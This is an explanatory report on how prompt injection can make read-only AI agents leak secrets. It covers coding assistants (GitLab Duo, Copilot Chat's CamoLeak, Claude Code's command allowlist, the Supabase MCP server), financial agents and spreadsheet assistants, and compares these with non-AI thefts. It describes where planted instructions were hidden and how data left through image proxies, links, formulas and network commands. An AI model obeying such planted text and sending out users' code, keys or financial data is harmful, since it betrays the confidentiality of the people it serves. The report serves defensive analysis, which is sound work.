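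Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes an attack on Duo, GitLab's assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers planted instructions in a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file there, Duo fetched code from one of the user's private projects and leaked it through an image in its answer. Duo followed planted instructions wherever the researchers put them, including in comments, descriptions of proposed changes and the code itself.

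Duo could also read confidential issues, private entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks where developers discuss flaws they have not yet fixed. Legit Security demonstrated the theft of source code, but said only that the same technique could steal confidential issues. OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless lists details of unfixed flaws among what the researchers leaked.

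The company reported the problem on 12 February 2025 and published its account on 22 May, after GitLab had fixed it. Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to sites outside gitlab.com.

GitHub already had a similar rule for Copilot Chat, which loaded images only from domains GitHub owned. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way around it. GitHub runs a service that fetches outside images so project pages can display them, and Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Mayraz used this service to get data out. EchoLeak had got past Microsoft's list of approved sites in much the same way.

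Mayraz first stole the description of an unpatched flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched all of the victim's code for keys to Amazon's cloud service and leaked what it found. An attacker does not need to know where a secret is, because the assistant can look for it. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* lists the same two kinds of data.

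Legit Security rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by switching off all images in Copilot Chat. This goes further than GitLab's fix, which works only as long as nothing under gitlab.com will pass data on to another site. But switching off images does not by itself prevent every leak. Mayraz had also got Copilot to put private code in a link, which would have sent the code out if the user clicked it.

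Legit Security sells security products to software companies, so it benefits from publicity about flaws like these. But GitLab confirmed the weaknesses in Duo, and GitHub removed a feature in response to CamoLeak, so the flaws were almost certainly real. It is less clear whether they harmed anyone. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classes CamoLeak as an incident with "realized harm", although the thefts that Mayraz described were demonstrations.

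Planted text could also make these assistants give dangerous advice. Duo recommended a malicious software package in one test, and the researchers got it to present a malicious code change as safe. A developer who relied on that review might approve the change, so an assistant that cannot edit code can still help an attacker alter it.

### A command-line agent and its list of safe commands

Command-line agents work on the developer's own computer, where they can read files and run commands. Some have a planning mode, in which they study a project and propose changes without making them. Others ask for approval before running a command, unless it seems harmless. In either case, someone has to decide which commands count as only reading.

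Anthropic made the wrong choice about which commands early versions of Claude Code could run without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that the agent could read any file in the project without asking. It asked before running most commands, except those on a built-in list. One command on the list displays the user's account name. Four others contact computers elsewhere on the internet, for example to check whether a server is reachable.

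Those four commands look read-only because they change nothing on the developer's computer, but whoever runs the computer at the other end can see what they send. The researcher showed that text planted in a project file could hijack Claude Code and make it leak API keys and environment variables without asking the developer for approval. API keys are passwords that programs use to log in to services. Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to a running program, and they often include passwords.

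NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". GitHub scored the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10, rating the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as none. The list therefore kept out damaging commands reasonably well but let through commands that could leak a secret.

The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 6 June in version 1.0.4. Most users received the fix automatically, and Anthropic later forced the remaining old versions to update. The researcher had found the flaw by giving Claude the list and asking which commands an attacker could misuse, and Claude picked out the same four. Anthropic might have found the problem in the same way before release. Claude also refused the researcher's first, direct attempts to steal a key, so its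 training gave some protection, but not enough.

Embrace The Red had proposed taking the four commands off the list so that a person would have to approve them. Approval helps only if the person reads the request carefully, and in Anthropic's later experiment most testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. Limiting which computers the agent can contact doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

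A planning mode needs the same care. If it allows any command that leaves files unchanged, it may also allow commands that send data out.

### A database connection with read-only credentials

Supabase hosts databases for websites and apps. Its MCP server lets a coding assistant query a database directly, which helps a developer find out, for instance, why a customer's order failed. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis showed that an attacker could use this connection to steal data.

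According to mcp.directory, a guide to MCP servers, a developer in the demonstration asked an assistant to read recent support tickets. The assistant followed instructions in one ticket and looked up a table of access tokens, which work like passwords. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025), adds that the assistant then wrote the private data into a text field that the attacker could see.

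This case is a useful test of read-only credentials because the attack needed a write to get the data out. Supabase offers a read-only mode that runs every query as a database user who cannot change anything, and disables tools that would alter a project in other ways. In this mode, the database would have blocked the attempt to write the tokens into the ticket, and the attack would have failed.

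But the assistant would still have read the tokens, so an attacker who knew that the database refused writes would only have needed another way to send them out.

| Exit | Effect of Supabase's read-only mode |
|---|---|
| A database field that the attacker can see | Closed |
| New code deployed on Supabase's servers | Closed |
| Images and links in the assistant's answer | Still open, if the chat window loads images or the user clicks links |
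| Web requests and other connected tools | Still open, if the assistant has them |
| Commands run on the developer's computer | Still open, if they can use the network |

The program in which the developer runs the assistant determines which of the remaining exits exist. General Analysis used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Supabase supplies only the database connection, so it cannot close exits in Cursor, and a developer cannot learn about them from the "read-only" option in Supabase's settings.

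Supabase says it introduced read-only mode because most people worry about a model deleting or changing their data, but it warns that "even in read-only mode, prompt injection remains the number one concern". Its example is a planted instruction to display all the personal information in a database. That would show the information to the developer, who may be entitled to see it. The attacker would get it only if there were also a way to send the information out.

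A narrower credential would have helped more than a read-only one. Supabase databases can have row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. Supabase says its MCP server does not bypass these rules, whereas mcp.directory says the assistant's credentials did. Both statements can be true, because the database can enforce its rules on ordinary users while exempting a privileged account, and Supabase acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. If the assistant had logged in with an account that could read only support tickets, it could not have fetched or leaked the tokens.

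Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default, but developers have to turn it on by adding it to the server's address. They have to do the same to limit the server to one project. Without that limit, the assistant can reach every project in the account.

Supabase also wrapped the results of each query in a warning not to follow instructions found there, and tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick. It experimented with using a model to look for dangerous content as well. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, the data of a live service with real customers. But it notes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database, so the people who most need this advice may be unable to follow it.

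As of September 2025, the company knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It has an interest in emphasising this, and General Analysis, a security firm, has an interest in its alarming headline, but they agree on how the data got out.

### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also expose passwords while doing what a developer asked. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the news site TechRadar on 22 November, reports such a case. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for human resources systems.

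This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout, which shows employers which AI tools their staff use and what they type into them. Udinmwen had already written about AI Scout in October, in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026). On a sales page, *AI security solutions for safer AI use*, NordLayer offers to protect confidential data from this kind of exposure. A company that sells the remedy therefore appears to have some connection with the story. The headline also relies on the assistant's own admission, and language models can describe their past behaviour wrongly. Logs of the ten sessions would be much better evidence.

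When an assistant reads a password, the password becomes part of the prompt, which usually goes to the company that runs the model. The password may also end up in a saved transcript. Either could be called a leak, because it would break a rule that only certain staff may see the password, but neither would give the password to a criminal.

In a small personal test of this kind of exposure, Kevin Roleke put realistic but fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked to look around the code and help set up the project, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. That request gives an agent a strong reason to open configuration files, so other tasks might expose less. But it is an ordinary request, and Roleke's result makes the TechRadar story easier to believe.

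There is stronger evidence about passwords that an assistant saves. When a developer approves a command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, it stores the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. If the developer later publishes the project with that file in it, anyone can read the password. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reported that the security company Apiiro had found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories on GitHub.

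InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in other places, a total of only 2,282. The Hacker News headline gives 1,122 as the number of files instead, which would explain the shortfall if some files held more than one secret. The other places included transcripts of chats with the agent and the history of earlier versions, where a password can remain after a developer has deleted it from the current files.

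Apiiro also sells security software, but the repositories are public, so other researchers can check its count. Legit Security found the same settings file in almost one in 100 of 154,420 extensions for VS Code, a popular code editor, though such a file does not necessarily contain a password.

Claude Code had only saved a note on the developers' computers. The developers then published the files themselves, so barring the agent from publishing anything would not have prevented these leaks.

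OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites a broader comparison by GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets. In 2025, AI-assisted changes to public code leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes made without AI. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people who rely on them may have less experience keeping passwords out of code.

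### What code reveals besides passwords

Someone who reads a company's code and the discussions around it can learn what it plans to sell. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public repositories, some showing unreleased features and others showing customer records. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the screenshots included billing records. These agents had permission to publish, so a read-only rule would have prevented the leak. But an assistant that can only read may see the same screens, and an attacker who hijacked it could ask what the company was about to launch.

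Private reports of unpatched flaws are also valuable, because they save an attacker the work of finding the flaws. A developer who reports a flaw privately usually explains where it is and what it allows, so that colleagues can fix it. Mayraz stole such a report in the CamoLeak test. The information is useful to an attacker until the company's customers have installed the fix.

Code and databases also reveal how a company's systems fit together. An assistant connected to Supabase in read-only mode can still list a database's tables, retrieve the code of server-side functions, and read logs from services such as user login and file storage. The table names alone may indicate what the company stores about its customers. An attacker couldn't log in with this information, but he would know where to look if he later obtained a password.

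For some companies, the code itself is the business secret. If the investment fund's developers have written a program that decides when to buy and sell, an assistant that can read it can explain the fund's strategy in a few sentences. The fund can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it would have to start trading differently to make a stolen strategy worthless.

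## What can be learned from an agent that reads financial accounts?

An investor's strategy can also be partly inferred from their accounts, and in 2026 several companies began letting AI agents read those accounts. All of them limit what an agent can do with the customer's money. They separately limit what it can see, and some of those limits are much looser.

### Three designs from 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI launched a feature that links ChatGPT to a user's bank, card and investment accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or change anything. The data comes through Plaid, which connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, Americans can now use the feature without a paid subscription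 and can also link a credit report. ChatGPT cannot pay bills, trade or file taxes through this feature. Apps from other companies can let it trade, and OpenAI's limits do not cover those apps.

The brokerage firm Interactive Brokers lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other AI apps to their accounts. Its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists what the AI can read, including positions, cash, profits and losses, past transactions and linked accounts. The AI can also draft an instruction, for example to buy 50 shares at a set price, but the instruction becomes an order only if the customer reviews and submits it.

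Robinhood, a brokerage app with about 27 million customers, goes further and lets the agent place orders. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can trade only in a separate account the customer opens for this purpose, but can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, order history and watchlists (lists of investments the customer is following). The agent can trade without asking for approval if the customer has told it to.

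| Design | What the agent can read | What it can do | Who places an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Finances feature | Balances, transactions, investments and debts in linked accounts | Nothing in those accounts | Nobody, through this feature |
| Interactive Brokers' connector | Positions, cash, profits and losses, past transactions, linked accounts | Draft instructions | The customer |
| Robinhood's agentic account | Every Robinhood account the customer has | Trade in one account | The agent, with or without approval |

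### Limits on trading and limits on reading

Suppose a Robinhood customer has $200,000 in an ordinary account and puts $1,000 in the agent's account. A hijacked agent could read everything in the ordinary account but could not trade in it. When Robinhood (2026) launched the service, it listed "limited account access" among its safety measures, but only trading access is limited.

Robinhood made a different choice for a virtual credit card it announced at the same time. An agent can shop with the card, but Quartz (2026) reported that the card doesn't give it access to the rest of the customer's account, so the company could probably have limited what the trading agent could see in a similar way. An agent that sees the whole portfolio can warn a customer who is about to buy more of a stock they already own too much of, but a customer who only wants to try out an agent with $1,000 doesn't need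 that.

Some customers may take on all the exposure of an agentic trading account but make little use of the trading. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, and that some seemed to use them mainly for research, according to one of the company's vice presidents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports more than 150,000 accounts by September.

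The approval step at Interactive Brokers, like others, protects money more than secrets. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades* ranks the firm between Robinhood and IG Australia, a broker whose connection to ChatGPT is read-only, based on what the agent can do. IG's connection still lets ChatGPT see a customer's positions, so choosing IG because it is read-only would do little for a customer worried about secrecy.

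OpenAI limits some of what ChatGPT can read. It hides full account numbers and tries to remove Social Security numbers from documents that users upload for its tax estimates, before the model receives the contents. It warns that the model may still see Social Security numbers in other uploads or in the user's Gmail. Users can also disconnect their accounts, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. But this does not delete past conversations, so a balance that ChatGPT has mentioned stays in the chat history until the user removes it.

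### Where the data could go

An attacker who wants this data still needs the other two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which are untrusted text that the agent reads and a way to send the data out. Robinhood itself suggests uses that involve untrusted text, such as asking the agent to look through news and industry reports or to weigh up what people are posting about a stock. Anyone can write such a post, and the agent would read it in the same session as the customer's portfolio.

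The ways data can leave depend on the AI app. Robinhood's customers can connect through apps including Claude Code, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok, and Interactive Brokers accepts any app that supports the Model Context Protocol. Like Supabase, the brokers cannot block these routes in another company's software, so two customers who have given their agents identical permissions may face different risks. Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer bears the risk from "any use of your data by third-party AI providers".

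### What each kind of data reveals

| What the agent reads | What it can reveal | Which design provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Balances and debts | Wealth, and how badly someone needs money | All three, though the brokers show less about debts |
| Bank and card transactions | Income, habits and regular payments | ChatGPT |
| Holdings | What someone has invested in, and how much | All three |
| Open orders | Trades someone wants but has not yet made | Interactive Brokers and Robinhood |
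| Watchlists and saved goals | Plans | Robinhood (watchlists) and ChatGPT (goals) |
| Past trades | Trading habits and, over time, strategy | Mainly Interactive Brokers and Robinhood |

ChatGPT has access to the most information about everyday life. It can list a user's subscriptions and upcoming bills. It can also save what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as a plan to buy a car early next year or a debt to the user's parents that no bank would have on record.

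The brokers' connections reveal more about trading. PromptArmor's *Interactive Brokers (IBKR) Connector Risk* lists tools for reading positions, orders and trades, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one for checking order status. An open order is often more sensitive than a holding. An outsider who sees only that the investment fund owns 400,000 shares in a brewer can't tell whether it plans to keep them. If he also sees that the fund sold 50,000 yesterday and has an order to sell another 50,000 today, he can guess that more sales will follow.

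An attacker may not have to work out a trading agent's strategy, because the customer has written it down. One of Robinhood's examples is an instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day, which is the whole strategy. If a trade seems wrong, Robinhood's support staff can also look up what the customer asked the agent to do.

An outsider might even learn an agent's rules without getting any information directly from the agent. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade options, considers an attacker who watches the public record of trades. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date, and each share has many different options, some rarely traded. If an agent with fixed rules makes most of the trades in one of them, the attacker may be able to work out the rules from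 those trades. This attack is part of a threat model, and it would not work if the agent's orders could not be picked out from thousands of others. A read-only agent places no orders, but an observer may still infer its user's intentions from its web searches, as described earlier.

### Tests on simulated banking agents

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text could get a fictitious banking agent to leak what it had read. The tests used the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, such as paying a bill or adding up a month's spending. The planted text instructed the agent to email some of the user's details to the attacker. One version targeted the balance and address, another targeted only the password, and the other two targeted the password with one or two other details.

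The attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models, and 40% of the time against Llama 4. The type of data made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time with the request that did not include a password, but only Llama 4 ever complied with the request for the password alone. When the attacker asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 leaked the password in three of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%), so these rates are rough. When the attacker asked for the password and two other details, four of the six models leaked at least some passwords.

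The researchers think safety training taught the models to protect passwords. This helps, but a model can recognise a password as secret much more easily than a number of shares, and customers often want to hide such ordinary-looking numbers in their financial accounts.

Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks and tested all 48 with GPT-4o. They report an average attack success rate of around 15%, although a detailed table gives 11.4%. The attacks worked best during tasks that involved account information, login details or security alerts, and less well during payments and questions about past spending. This is worrying for read-only agents, because customers want them for looking up account information. But questions about past spending are lookups too, so lookups are not always riskier than payments.

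The detailed table also compares defences on the 48 tasks.

| Defence (GPT-4o) | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Marking tool results as data | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Detecting injections | 1.5% | 47.9% |
| Offering only the tools the task needs | 1.0% | 83.3% |

The last defence, limiting the agent's tools, did best on both measures. An agent looking up a balance does not need to send email, so removing that tool can stop data from leaving by email even if the attack is not recognised.

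The results may not fully apply to the designs above. The attacker wanted the agent to send an email, which ChatGPT's Finances feature, for example, cannot do by itself. In some of the tests, the scoring also counted data that merely appeared in the agent's answer, although nothing has leaked if only the customer sees that answer. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones resist such attacks better.

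*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, in 31 simulated financial jobs, such as approving loans and handling insurance claims. On average, attacks succeeded from 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. An attacker who could try all eight of the study's techniques would do better. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, single attempts succeeded 7.4% of the time, but at least one technique worked on 20.6% of the weaknesses tested. Only about 12% of those weaknesses involved leaking information, and the main results combine them with others such as fraudulent approvals. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily someone can manipulate these models than of how well the models keep secrets.

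Most research on trading agents also focuses on wrongful actions. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), for instance, fed agents false news and account records to see how badly they would trade. Wang and Saxena found that 17 of the 26 systems in their options study could trade without a person's approval and that none checked where the text they read came from. But Wang and Saxena assumed that the attacker could not see the victim's positions or balance. That assumption makes sense in a study of trading losses, but it leaves open how easily an attacker could get this information.

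### Leaks from spreadsheet assistants

The clearest documented leak from a financial assistant involved Ramp, a financial software company whose AI assistant edits spreadsheets without asking for approval. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a user who opens a confidential spreadsheet of a company's figures and forecasts, adds a table of industry statistics from an outside source, and asks the assistant to compare the two. Instructions hidden in the table make the assistant insert a formula that sends the confidential figures to the attacker's server.

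This was a demonstration, and PromptArmor did not report any theft from a customer. The assistant could edit the user's own spreadsheet, so it was not read-only. But it did not need to move money or send a message, so the restrictions that the banks' and brokers' customers rely on would not have prevented the leak. An analyst might ask for the same comparison with industry figures every week.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp confirmed on 14 March that it had received the report. Ramp fixed the flaw two days later and blamed the delay on a change in how it handled such reports.

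PromptArmor had found nearly the same problem in Claude for Excel. That assistant did ask for approval, but the request did not show the formulas it was about to insert, so even a careful user could not have spotted the leak. Anthropic now shows a red warning with the full formula whenever a formula could contact an outside server. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a more serious version, in which instructions in one sheet could expose other workbooks in the user's account, even if the user had told ChatGPT to ask before making edits. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such products, but Ramp and Anthropic both changed their software after its findings.

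### Has anyone stolen a trading strategy this way?

There seems to be no public case of someone stealing a trading strategy through an AI agent. The brokers' connections date only from 2026, and most Robinhood customers have not opened an agentic account. Attackers may also prefer passwords and personal data, which they can use or sell without knowing how to trade.

A theft of this kind would be hard to notice, though. The victim's money would still be there, and their trades would go through at slightly worse prices, which often happens for other reasons. The best evidence of what leaked trading plans are worth therefore comes from older cases that did not involve AI.

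### What it is worth to know that someone is selling

An investor who sells a large number of shares usually splits the sale into smaller orders over several days, because selling everything at once would push the price down. Anyone who learns of the plan can sell the same stock first and buy it back more cheaply once the investor's sales have lowered the price. The investor then gets less for the remaining shares.

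*Brokers and order flow leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2019) looked for this pattern in records of trades by large investors. It found that when a fund had to sell much of its portfolio quickly, clients of the brokers handling the sales were more likely to sell alongside the fund than to buy from it. Selling alongside the fund earned these clients about 25 basis points (0.25%) over ten days and raised the fund's cost of selling by 40%.

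On a $10 million trade, 0.25% is $25,000. If a fund selling $100 million of shares would normally lose $500,000 because its own sales lower the price, a 40% increase in that loss would cost it another $200,000.

In a draft with the same title, Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018) explain that they reached these results by identifying about 400 rapid sales between 1999 and 2014, which involved around 20 stocks each on average. A broker that handled a large enough share of a fund's orders could probably tell that the fund was in trouble. The clients who traded most and paid these brokers the most commission were the most likely to join the selling. Within ten days, investors bought back 30% to 42% of the positions they had sold alongside the fund, which suggests that many had not changed their minds about the companies.

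The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed a broker passing on a secret. The researchers therefore checked whether the clients had reacted to the same bad news as the fund. The pattern remained when they left out recessions, and also when they left out sales around company results or other negative news. It also appeared after a trading scandal in 2003, when customer withdrawals forced 27 groups of funds to sell. Leaks by brokers are therefore the most likely explanation.

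The comparison with AI agents is closest when the user is a professional investor. The funds in the study used 29 brokers on average, partly so that no single broker would see the full sale. An assistant that reads all of a fund's holdings and orders has access to what the fund tried to hide from each broker, so an attacker who hijacked it could learn more than any one of them knew.

The attacker would also need the information in time to trade on it. A broker sees orders as they arrive, whereas a hijacked agent reveals only what it reads in the session when the attack works. Information that is a day old can still be useful, because investors who make a large trade often continue in the same direction for several days, but it is worth much less once they finish. The attacker also needs enough money to trade on what he learns, or a buyer for the information who has enough.

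The comparison does not hold for most private investors. Someone who buys $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% does not move its price, so nobody can profit by buying first. Knowing the same rule could be valuable if a fund followed it with $10 million. The figures of 25 basis points and 40% also come from forced sales, when a fund cannot wait for a better price. Someone who knew about an ordinary trade by the same fund would probably profit less.

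### Trading on stolen news

Leaked information can be worth far more if it will change a share's price as soon as it becomes public. In August 2015 the SEC, the American markets regulator, charged 32 defendants over a scheme to trade on stolen press releases (SEC, 2015). It alleged that two hackers broke into at least two newswires, the services companies use to publish announcements, and copied hundreds of earnings announcements before publication over five years. It also alleged that traders who received them made more than $100 million.

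In one instance, a company sent a lowered profit forecast to a newswire 36 minutes before the newswire published it. The traders began betting against the company's shares ten minutes after the company sent the forecast, and made $511,000 when the price fell. Two of the defendants soon agreed to pay $30 million to settle the SEC's case, according to Orrick's *Traders Who Allegedly Profited from Hacked News Releases Settle With SEC* (2015). The SEC had alleged that they made $25 million.

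The hackers made this money without changing the announcements, so limiting the newswires' computers to reading them would not have stopped the scheme.

An agent that reads a customer's brokerage account rarely sees inside information, but one that helps a listed company's finance staff prepare results might. In PromptArmor's test, Ramp's assistant leaked a company's confidential figures. An attacker could receive such a leak soon enough to trade on it. When Cato tested ReLeak's file route on Copilot, the data arrived within eight minutes of the end of the chat.

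The newswires were an unusually rich target, however, because many companies sent them announcements. An attacker who hijacks one analyst's assistant gets only what that analyst can read, which may not include any unpublished results that day. To match the 2015 scheme, he would have to hijack assistants at many companies shortly before they reported, and avoid drawing attention with his trades. The SEC said it had exposed the scheme using software that searches for suspicious trading patterns, so a theft that leaves no trace in a company's own records may still be visible in the market.

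## How does stolen reading help a later attack?

The traders in the newswire scheme profited directly from what the hackers had read. Other attackers use stolen information to break into another system, so a loss of confidentiality in the first becomes a loss of integrity in the second. Suppose the analyst's assistant cannot send, change or pay anything, but an attacker gets it to reveal the password for the fund's payment system. He can then log in and make a payment himself.

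Two large thefts from companies show how attackers use what they have read. Neither began with prompt injection, so they are better evidence of how useful the information is than of how easily an attacker can get it from an agent.

### Which facts are useful

| What the attacker learns | Example from the analyst's assistant | What it helps him do | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A password that a colleague once emailed | Log in as someone at the fund | Until someone changes it |
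| Login codes | A one-time code in her inbox | Complete a login | Usually minutes |
| People and current business | Who approves payments, and which invoice is due on Friday | Make a false request believable | Days for an invoice, often years for a person's role |
| The agent's own tools and limits | Which accounts it can read, and whether it can open web pages | Plan a better attack on the agent | Until a developer changes the agent |

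Credentials are the easiest stolen data to use. Coding assistants have exposed many of them, and SearchLeak could have exposed login codes. An attacker has to use a login code at once, but a password can work for years if nobody notices the theft.

Knowledge of people and current business is harder to invalidate than a stolen password, because the fund cannot easily change who approves its payments or which suppliers it owes money. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who controls an email assistant can write to the victim's contacts from the victim's own account and in the victim's style. A read-only assistant cannot send such a message, so the attacker has to use another account. This gives a careful recipient one clue that something is wrong, but the attacker can still copy the victim's style and mention the right invoice.

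Facts about the agent itself are useful mainly for attacking the same agent again. An attacker who knows what it can read and how it can send data out can avoid attempts that would fail and might alert someone.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves copied customer records from hundreds of organisations that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many of these organisations had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records, and the thieves had stolen the access tokens for those connections.

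The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* reports that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub from March to June, downloaded code from it and studied the company's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had entered the GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, but the published findings don't describe anyone tricking the chatbot. The tokens let the intruder query Salesforce from their own computers without going through Drift.

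In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. The thieves copied the records, then searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that they searched for logins to companies' private networks too. The thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts.

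Customer records contain passwords because people paste them into support requests. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects websites, does not ask customers for passwords or keys, but some include them when asking for technical help. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, other victims reported that their stolen support records included details of how customers had set up their systems. Those details are harder for a customer to replace than a token.

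Cloudflare also published a timeline of what the thieves did in its Salesforce account:

- **12–13 August:** They logged in, listed the kinds of records in the account and retrieved a first batch of support cases.
- **14 August:** Over several hours, they counted customers and users, studied how support staff assign and escalate cases, and checked how many requests the system would accept.
- **16 August:** After almost two days without activity, they returned to count the support cases.
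- **17 August:** They copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

In every step listed before the deletion, the thieves only read or copied data. A rule against changing records would have stopped them from deleting evidence, but not from taking the data. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, and reconstructed the events from logs the thieves had not deleted.

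The theft shows the risk in the credentials behind an agent. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the token for Drift's connection let its holder read the text of support cases. An attacker who hijacked an agent with the same access would still have needed a way to send the text out. The thieves had the token and didn't need one, so blocking images and links in the chatbot's answers would not have stopped them.

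### Did the Drift theft lead to further attacks?

Cloudflare expected the thieves to use the stolen records against the customers of the affected companies. There is some evidence that they were already trying this. On 9 August, three days before they first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested an access token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The token was not valid. Cloudflare does not know where they got it, but suggests it may have come from another company that used Drift.

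A larger incident in November 2025 involved Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reported that more than 200 Salesforce accounts might be affected and traced the attack to the Drift theft. If that link is correct, information stolen in one attack enabled another on a similar scale.

The investigation did not confirm this. Gainsight hired Mandiant, which had also investigated the Drift theft. According to Gainsight's *Mandiant investigation summary*, Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in the company's logs. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, adds that someone claiming to be the attacker had emailed Mandiant 285 Salesforce tokens associated with Gainsight. Mandiant could not identify the tokens' source and found no evidence that they had come from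 Gainsight's systems. Gainsight has an interest in this conclusion, but its logs went back a year, far enough to cover the Drift theft. The connection between the two incidents is plausible but unproven.

### Midnight Blizzard

A theft of email from Microsoft provides stronger evidence that stolen information leads to further break-ins. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that Midnight Blizzard, a group working for the Russian state, had copied emails and attached documents from its staff. The group got in in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account. It reached a very small percentage of Microsoft's email accounts, including accounts belonging to senior leaders and to cybersecurity and legal staff.

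The group seems to have looked first for information about itself. An attacker who knows what defenders have found can change whatever gave him away, so these emails could be useful even if they contained no passwords.

In January, Microsoft said it had no evidence of access to its source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and Microsoft began warning those customers. Microsoft thought the group might also be using the emails to build up "a picture of areas to attack". The group was guessing more passwords too, and some parts of the attack grew as much as tenfold in February.

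The American government treated the rest of the stolen correspondence as a risk too. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, required federal agencies to reset any login details exposed in their emails with Microsoft. Every affected agency also had until 30 April 2024 to identify the full content of its stolen correspondence and analyse what the loss meant for its security, even if its emails had contained no passwords. An agency has to read its stolen emails to find out what else an attacker now knows.

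This theft involved no AI agent, and it took more than reading. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the group created new applications and a new user account, and granted itself access to mailboxes, before collecting the mail. Stricter limits on changing permissions might therefore have prevented the theft, but they would not have made the emails less useful once the group had them.

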